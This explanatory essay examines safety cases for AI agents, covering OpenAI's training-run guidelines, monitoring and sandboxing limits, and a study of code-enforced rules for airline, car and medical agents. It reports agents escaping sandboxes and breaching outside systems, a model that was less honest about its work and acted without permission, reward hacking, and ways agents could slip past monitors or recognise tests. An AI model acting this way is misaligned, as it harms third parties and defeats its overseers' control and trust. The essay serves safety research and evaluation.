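Ginkgo's staff could check GPT-5's recipes with a short program because the model only chose amounts of ingredients from a stocked list. With a web browser, a command line and an instruction to cut the cost of making protein, the same model could have ordered supplies, rewritten the laboratory's software or emailed a competitor, and a list of permitted volumes would not have covered those actions.

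### Why the list of hazards is never finished

One prompt in a hazard and operability study is "provided when not intended". This has a definite meaning for coolant in a pipe, but applied to a command line it covers every command the user would not have wanted.

The main problem with a general-purpose agent is that the harm an action can do depends on which computer the agent is connected to. A command to delete a folder might tidy up a test copy or erase a hospital's records. The number of possible actions matters less, since a warehouse robot can also take endless different routes, yet the bad ones all end in the same few harms, such as striking or crushing someone.

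An operational design domain is just as hard to write. It would have to describe the websites, files, accounts and instructions the agent may encounter, many of which other people write and change. Unlike a driverless taxi, which can't add roads to its area, an agent with a command line can also change its own operating conditions by installing software or finding a password that opens another system.

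The safety case is harder to make for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model trained for long-running work. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. As a hypothetical example, if an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something unwanted at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that it does so at least once is 0.2 per cent in a 20-step task and 39 per cent in a 5,000-step task.

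### Safety in a setting and safety of a model

McDermid and colleagues call the traditional approach "downstream" safety. Engineers start from a hazard in a particular setting, such as a wrong dose from a syringe pump, and work back to its causes. In "upstream" safety, developers assess what a model could do no matter who uses it, such as evade human control or help a non-expert make a biological weapon.

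Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly manage risk by setting capability thresholds and adding safeguards when a model reaches one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

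One advantage of upstream assessment is that a developer can do it before knowing who will use the model. But assessing something without its context is difficult even for simple machines, which have far fewer uses than a language model. One of McDermid's team advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one to every wheel or use them only at the rear, and analysing all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car.

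McDermid and colleagues also argue that a capability is not a hazard. They compare a capability to an aircraft engine burst, a single event with far-reaching consequences because it cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines. Whether a capability does harm depends on the setting. For example, a model that can acquire computers and run more copies of itself might use them to make pictures of cats or to search for signs of cancer.

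The safety implications of test results also depend on where the model is used. Attempts to trick models into breaking their rules can succeed tens of per cent of the time, whereas safety engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours. These rates can't be compared directly, because a successful trick doesn't always cause an unsafe failure. A model that gives in to one trick in five may do little harm in a recipe app but be intolerable in a chemical plant.

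The York researchers would like upstream tests to identify types of failure that downstream engineers can use. For example, models often do worse on data unlike their training data, so an engineer could ask whether German road signs differ enough from French ones to mislead a particular car. McDermid and colleagues admit that their version of this idea is speculative and needs more research.

### Inability, safeguards and trust

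Without a complete list of hazards, the developer has to argue about the model and whatever surrounds it. McDermid and colleagues summarise "building block" arguments that other researchers have proposed for this.

The simplest argument is inability, the claim that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if it or its user tried. To support this, skilled testers try to bring out the dangerous behaviour, including by training the model further. The developer also has to show that the testers were good enough, because a weak team's failure is little evidence of inability. McDermid and colleagues doubt that the argument can be strong while nobody fully understands how the models work.

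An inability argument also expires. Suppose an attack takes 40 hours of skilled work, a model can manage five-hour tasks, and this length doubles every four months. The argument would last a year. If someone then found a way to double the length of task the existing model could manage, the argument would last only eight months. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI could then no longer base its safety case for Astra on a lack of hacking ability.

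The next argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model attempted it. The safeguards might isolate the model, limit what it can reach, monitor it, or stop it. The evidence comes from tests in which people and other models try to get past the safeguards. This argument is the most similar to the safety case for a warehouse robot, whose scanner stops it whatever the planner does.

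A sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, may hold one model and fail to hold its successor, whereas a scanner that detects a leg-sized cylinder this year will still detect legs next year. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped their environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

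These incidents affect the other arguments too. A developer tests whether a model is unable to do something dangerous by giving it the chance to do it, on the assumption that nobody outside the test can get hurt. The test therefore needs its own safety argument.

Monitoring also has weaknesses. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reported several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

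If a model might be able to defeat the safeguards, the developer has to argue that it would not try. This is the argument from trustworthiness. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research assess four claims of this kind, which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

- Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
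- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, a clean record might mean only that nobody had noticed the problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to the Romanian news report *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* (Mediafax).

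Passing a test is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would work against its developer, and a test exposes 95 per cent of such models when they do not recognise it. A clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6 per cent. If such models would recognise the test 80 per cent of the time, and behave well whenever they did, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 8 per cent.

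A newer model is not necessarily more trustworthy than its predecessor. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people intend. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

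In a fourth argument, deference, the developer relies on an AI adviser's judgement that the model is safe. McDermid and colleagues call this "highly questionable". An adviser trained on the same data as the model could share its blind spots, just as two scanners mounted at the same height could miss the same obstacle.

Most developers will combine these arguments. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, alignment and system-wide controls become more important.

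### OpenAI's safety case for a training run

According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a developer typically prepares a safety case before a major decision, such as whether to deploy a system. By 2026, OpenAI had reason to make its case earlier, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not yet a product. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

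On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model in training attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. An agent may use tools in these attempts, so it can do damage before anyone decides to release it. Developers should prepare a structured safety case before a frontier RL run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese technology report.

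OpenAI organises the technical part around alignment, containment and monitoring. The table restates each as a claim, using the measures described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The last column gives examples of what could defeat each claim.

| Claim | What OpenAI wants developers to do | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training will not teach the model to misbehave | Review the training data by hand and with agents, penalise cheating, and track whether models recognise tests | A task that rewards cheating in a way no reviewer noticed |
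| The model cannot get out | Attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch, using saved copies from frontier training runs | A later copy that finds a flaw earlier ones missed |
| Staff will notice misconduct and stop it in time | Run a live monitor that misses little, alert someone on call, and keep tamper-proof records | Harm that happens before anyone responds |

The first claim is about reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing what the task's designers wanted. If training rewards this, the model may learn to do it more often.

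OpenAI recommends that automated graders never see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to leave out signs of misbehavior, which would give monitors less evidence. Graders accidentally had access to this reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. A reviewer therefore needs evidence of how the developer actually set up the training run, as well as the developer's policy.

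The reviewer of a training run also has to approve a model that does not exist yet. Waymo can test a finished release before it carries passengers, but the evidence for a training run has to come from earlier runs, smaller runs and copies of the model saved during training. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and looked for more evidence of alignment. The safety case needs updating as the run proceeds, because the model may become able to do things it could not do at the start.

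Several senior managers should review the case, and each should be able to veto the run. OpenAI's guidelines name the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for the run should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically. This would improve on the rule OpenAI described in August. Under that rule, it aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. The whole process could take an hour, and Knight Capital's losses took 45 minutes. Pausing a run is a good safe state only while the model is contained, because a pause does not undo anything the agent has already done to someone else's computer.

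OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only RL training, not deployment.

Thezvi thinks that following them fully would be a vast improvement, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One worry is that the list of remaining risks developers are supposed to provide can omit risks nobody has thought of. He also wants attempted misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. McDermid and colleagues make a similar suggestion about Google DeepMind's safety framework, which sets a target for the number of incidents. If several safeguards stand between a model and a catastrophe, developers can learn something each time one of them has to act, instead of waiting for all of them to fail.

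Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, makes a more basic objection. He thinks OpenAI should train only if it can guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems, but instead assumes the training must happen and tries to minimise incidents. In the terms used for warehouse robots, he wants non-interference to be a constraint, while OpenAI treats it more like a penalty to weigh against the benefits of training. A literal guarantee is probably impossible, but the objection is partly fair because the owners of those systems did not agree to the trade-off.

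OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, two days after publishing the guidelines. It had barred the models from live internet access and used teams of agents to attack its defences. In November, OpenAI said its new requirements, including safety cases, were slowing its releases.

OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, assess its models and safeguards alongside the safety cases. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. This gives outsiders more than an internal veto does, although thezvi points out that it is less than the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

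### Does safety engineering still apply?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), want safety cases for frontier AI to draw on established safety engineering. They note that proponents often justify these cases by pointing to their use in safety-critical industries. That justification is good only if safety cases for AI also use the methods behind those industries' record, such as keeping the safety case up to date throughout a system's life.

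Habli and colleagues make a broader proposal with the BIG argument, which stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". They divide the safety case into four connected parts:

- an ethics argument, about trade-offs between safety and values such as privacy and fairness;
- a system argument, about the hazards of the whole product and its setting;
- an argument about any model trained for one specific purpose;
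- an argument about any general-purpose model, its dangerous capabilities and its guardrails.

The parts of the safety case have to inform one another. In one example, an AI system recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. Doctors know that a drug that raises blood pressure is dangerous for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Engineers can then penalize the model during training for recommending the drug in such cases. If they had tested only the model's general capabilities, they might never have looked for this mistake.

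The York group objects that most work on frontier safety cases stops at the fourth part, concentrating on large-scale dangers with little coverage of the more immediate harms that occur when companies build these models into products. Habli and colleagues add that researchers rarely define "capability", which makes it hard to know what a claim of inability rules out.

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned. He also wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with redundant systems that keep a human error from becoming a disaster, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. But he calls for a new science of controlling dangerous agents too, so he does not think older industries' methods are enough.

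Some AI safety researchers think the comparison with aircraft and reactors is misleading, and that an AI agent is more like an employee who may be working against the company. Engineers can understand and test each of an aircraft's many parts, whereas an agent may consist of little more than its tools and one model that nobody fully understands. More importantly, an agent might wait to misbehave until nobody is checking it, which a faulty brake cannot do.

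Suppose a monitor catches 99 out of 100 kinds of forbidden action. If an agent's mistakes are spread evenly among those kinds, one mistake in 100 gets through. Three such monitors with independent gaps would let through one in a million. A safety case can use that figure for accidents, but the figure is almost useless for an agent that has found an action all three monitors miss and wants to use it, because that agent gets through every time.

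The York group makes several concessions. Habli and colleagues admit that the evidence for safety cases is thin and call the work on dangerous capabilities "significant and essential". McDermid and colleagues describe general-purpose AI as beyond what established methods can analyse.

The critics also concede that a developer would not have to treat a model as an opponent if it could show that the model was trustworthy, though nobody yet knows how to show this. One participant guesses that a good case for a very powerful model that people barely understand might reduce the risk of disaster to between 1 and 5 per cent. He calls that level horrifying, but thinks a company might still have reason to go ahead in an emergency such as an impending war. Others reply that if developers cannot write a convincing case for a system, the public should know that before the developers build it.

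The critics are right that failure rates from ordinary testing do not transfer to a system that may search for gaps. Developers should still write down their claims and assumptions, because such a system could exploit a hidden assumption. McDermid and colleagues see merit in a proposal that addresses both points, in which the developer writes a safety case, a separate team writes a "risk case" against it, and regulators read both. OpenAI's guidelines include a similar exercise, a "pre-mortem" in which people assume that a run has gone wrong and write dissents explaining why, but regulators would need to see those dissents as well as the case that the managers approved.

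## Language-model agents restricted to a fixed job

An airline that lets a language model handle bookings can give the model only a few booking tools and base its safety case on what those tools can do. It does not have to show that the model is trustworthy in general. Ginkgo similarly gave GPT-5 only a list of ingredients.

Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied the limits of this approach. They reviewed the tests researchers use to judge agents, worked out which safety rules code could enforce, and measured what happened when it did.

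### Rules that someone can check

The team searched for benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that measure the safety or security of tool-using agents. They narrowed 553 papers to 80 benchmarks and looked for rules definite enough to check an agent's actions against.

In 49 of the 80, the agent received no safety instructions. One of these required the agent to refuse to forge a passport, although nobody had told it that safety comes before obedience. Another 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. A sales benchmark treated a question about whether a customer was a good prospect as a breach of privacy in one task, but required an answer to an almost identical question in another.

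Five of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific agents had checkable rules covering all of the agent's work, while none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did. If the type of agent made no difference, the chance of all five falling in the domain-specific group would be about 1 in 450. This supports the idea that rules are easier to write for a bounded job. But the other 20 domain-specific benchmarks had no such rules, so somebody still has to write them. Benchmarks also reflect what researchers choose to test, which may differ from what an airline or hospital needs.

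### How many rules code can enforce

Hong and colleagues then sorted the rules for three domain-specific agents.

| Agent's job | Benchmark | Where the rules came from | Rules that code could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | τ²-Bench | The benchmark | 42 of 51 |
| Voice assistant in a car | CAR-bench | The benchmark | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records assistant | MedAgentBench | Language models, for this study | 34 of 57 |

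Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74 per cent), and 88 of those needed only simple checks. The most common check compares a request with the records before a tool acts on it, as a pre-trade control compares an order with a limit. Other simple checks reject badly formed requests, make the program itself ask the user for confirmation, or replace the model's reply with fixed wording. The other five enforceable rules, all medical, needed code that tracks the order of earlier steps or where information came from.

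The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so the team had a model write one and added rules from an automated version of STPA, a hazard analysis method. The analysis produced 5,138 candidate rules, and the team used a small sample of them. No doctor reviewed the result. Excluding this synthetic policy, the enforceable share would be 86 per cent, based on only two benchmarks.

### One rule, enforced three ways

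The airline's policy forbids the agent to cancel a booking if the passenger has already flown any part of it. The simplest way to apply this rule is to put it in the prompt, the model's written instructions. The model then has to check the flights against the rule and refuse to cancel, even if the customer insists that the plane never left. If it fails, the benchmark's cancellation tool cancels the booking without showing an error. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested a low-cost agent on the same airline tasks and found that 78 per cent of its failures were silent in this way.

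The airline could instead have a second model judge each cancellation before it goes through. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a judge that also considers the conversation and sends the agent advice when it blocks an action. A judge can catch many of the first model's mistakes, but it makes mistakes too. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) audited the complaints of a model that reviewed agents' work afterwards. It had wrongly objected to 18 activations of phone roaming, which were allowed because the customer's line was abroad.

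A judge also adds delay, an average of 4.8 seconds per ordinary task in one comparison in *Jev-Guard* (2026). A customer may still get past both the agent and the judge by trying repeatedly. Suppose the agent gives in to one attempt in 100 and the judge misses one bad cancellation in 20. If these failures are independent, one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, and someone who automates 2,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

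The third option is to put the check inside the cancellation tool:

1. The agent calls the tool with a booking number.
2. The tool looks up the flights in the airline's own database.
3. If any flight has departed, or its status is missing, the tool leaves the booking alone and returns the reason.
4. Otherwise, it cancels the booking.

Neither the customer's story nor the number of attempts affects this check. Rejecting a missing status also matters, because missing information can otherwise let an action through, as when Citigroup's software accepted an order whose value it could not calculate.

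The safety case still has to show that the database is up to date, that no other tool can produce the same refund, and that the programmer wrote the rule correctly. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned the airline policy into 16 coded rules, which gave the right answer in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. A mistake in such a rule recurs whenever the same situation comes up.

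Meta's account-recovery assistant for Instagram had the narrow job of helping people get back into locked accounts, but this restriction did not protect users when a software check failed. The software was supposed to send a password-reset link only to an email address already on the account. Because of a bug, it did not compare the address it was given with the one on the account, and attackers hijacked 20,225 accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* gives a larger total from The New York Times, which includes other effects on users. Meta dated the incident to 17 April and found the flaw on 31 May. It said that the tool itself "functioned as intended" and blamed a separate part of the code.

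### What the checks changed

In the third part of the study, Hong and colleagues ran agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5 with and without code checks. The agents always had the full policy in their prompts.

| Agent's job | Model | Tasks | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
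| Airline | GPT-5 | 50 | 20%, plus 10% unclear | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, hostile users | GPT-5 | 50 | 62% | – | – |

With the checks on, violations fell to zero in every row, but this was guaranteed because the team counted only violations that the checks would block. A better test would use a separate set of rules to look for violations the checks had missed. *NOMOS* (2026) does this with hand-written rules, but its developers added two of the 11 retail rules only after an audit, so a separate set can also be incomplete.

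The counts also depend on the definition of a violation. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, all probably weaker than GPT-5, on airline, retail and telecom tasks and found forbidden changes to the records in only about 2 per cent of unchecked runs. They counted only changes that went through, whereas Hong and colleagues also counted a task as unsafe if the agent could not supply the information needed for a check.

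The increases in task success in the car and medical tests are unlikely to be due to chance. The increases in the airline tests could be, and GPT-5's was one extra task. The team attributes the increases to blocked agents learning from an error message which rule they broke, then trying something permitted.

Other results suggest that checks do not reliably improve success. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, four checks raised GPT-4o-mini's success on the airline tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. But Sankar and colleagues found that the Qwen models' success fell from 72.7 per cent without checks to 70.9 per cent when the agent was told why its request had failed, and to 68.9 per cent when it was not. Only the fall to 68.9 per cent is clearly more than chance. In a separate test, they withheld permission for all changes to records. This cut the success rate of direct attempts to make the agents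 misbehave from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent.

The medical test provides some evidence that narrower tools alone reduce rule-breaking. GPT-5 broke rules in 39 per cent of ordinary tasks when it had generic tools and had to write its own requests to the records system. With eight tools, each for one kind of request, it broke rules in 23 per cent, before the team added any checks. Task success also fell, from 64 to 59 per cent.

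A fixed job therefore makes part of the safety case independent of the model. If the airline replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5, the cancellation tool will still reject flown bookings, just as a warehouse robot will still stop after an update to its route planner. An airline that relied on the prompt instead would have to measure the violation rate again for every new model.

Because a benchmark run cost about $80, the study covered few models and could have missed small effects. The researchers used another language model to simulate the users. They left out ten of the enforceable medical rules because they lacked the medical knowledge to write the checks.

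### What code could not enforce

The rules that code could not enforce were mostly about conversation and judgement. Code can check a refund against a booking, but it cannot reliably detect whether the agent has invented a fact in a free-form reply or whether a medical assistant has stayed neutral. A rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks is also hard to enforce in code, because someone has to decide what counts as asking.

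Engineers can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This rule is easy to enforce, but the tools would stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

The order of steps is a partial exception. Code can require the agent to look up a booking before changing it, because both steps are tool calls. It is harder to make the agent ask for a customer's details before asking about the trip, because it can ask both questions without using a tool. The airline could use a separate agent for each stage of the conversation, but would have to redesign the system. *PolicyGuide* (2026) also extends guidance from single actions to the whole workflow. In its telecom tasks, the customer has to carry out some steps that the agent cannot.

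Replies can do harm even if every tool call is correct. Sankar and colleagues found that attacks aimed at the reply text succeeded in 41.0 per cent of customer-service and travel runs without checks and 30.2 per cent with them. An airline could send high-risk replies as fixed text and have a second model review the rest, but the claim about the reviewed replies would depend on that model's error rate.

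### Is one layer of checks enough?

Hong and colleagues excluded robotics papers from their review, but robots provide the strongest case for checking at several stages. In the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single layer of enforcement can make a language-model agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times.

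The paper's example is a care-home robot that has to visit three residents and bring them water if they need it. Before the robot sets off, the first layer checks that the caregiver is allowed to give this order and that the plan respects rest periods. The second layer uses sensor data to check current conditions, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. While the robot moves, the third layer stops it for a resident in the corridor and limits the force of its arm. Each layer depends on the previous one having worked correctly.

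These layers are not backups for one another, since the robot is safe only if all three work. If they work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all do is at least:

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

With the paper's illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, this guarantees only 77 per cent. More favourable assumptions about how the early checks help the later ones raise the estimate to about 86 per cent, which would still be far too low for a care home.

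The argument shows that checking only the robot's plan is not enough, since nobody can know at nine o'clock whether a resident will step into the corridor at ten past. But it does not show that every agent needs three layers. Bensalem and colleagues require the first check to finish before the system observes the world, because actions can be irreversible. That is a reason to check before acting, but reading a database changes nothing, so it need not wait for that check. The cancellation tool can confirm the customer's identity and the flight's status in one step, before it cancels anything. It has to look up the flight's status anyway to determine whether the policy allows the cancellation.

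The requirement makes more sense for a robot that has to drive into a room to see what is there. The third layer also needs something to monitor during the action. The paper assumes that any realistic agent can fail while acting, even under approved conditions, but a database can check and cancel a booking in a single transaction, with no step in between for a third layer to control.

The proof also covers a single component that does all the checks in sequence, but counts it as three layers with hidden boundaries. This makes the conclusion hard to refute, and makes it a claim about the number of separate checks rather than components. Making the boundaries visible is still useful, because a reviewer can then test each check separately.

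An airline needs more than one kind of protection because its cancellation tool can refuse to cancel every booking that has already been flown while the agent wrongly tells a customer that a refund is on its way. On Instagram, attackers who reset a password still could not log in if the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, a second protection that did not depend on the missing email check.
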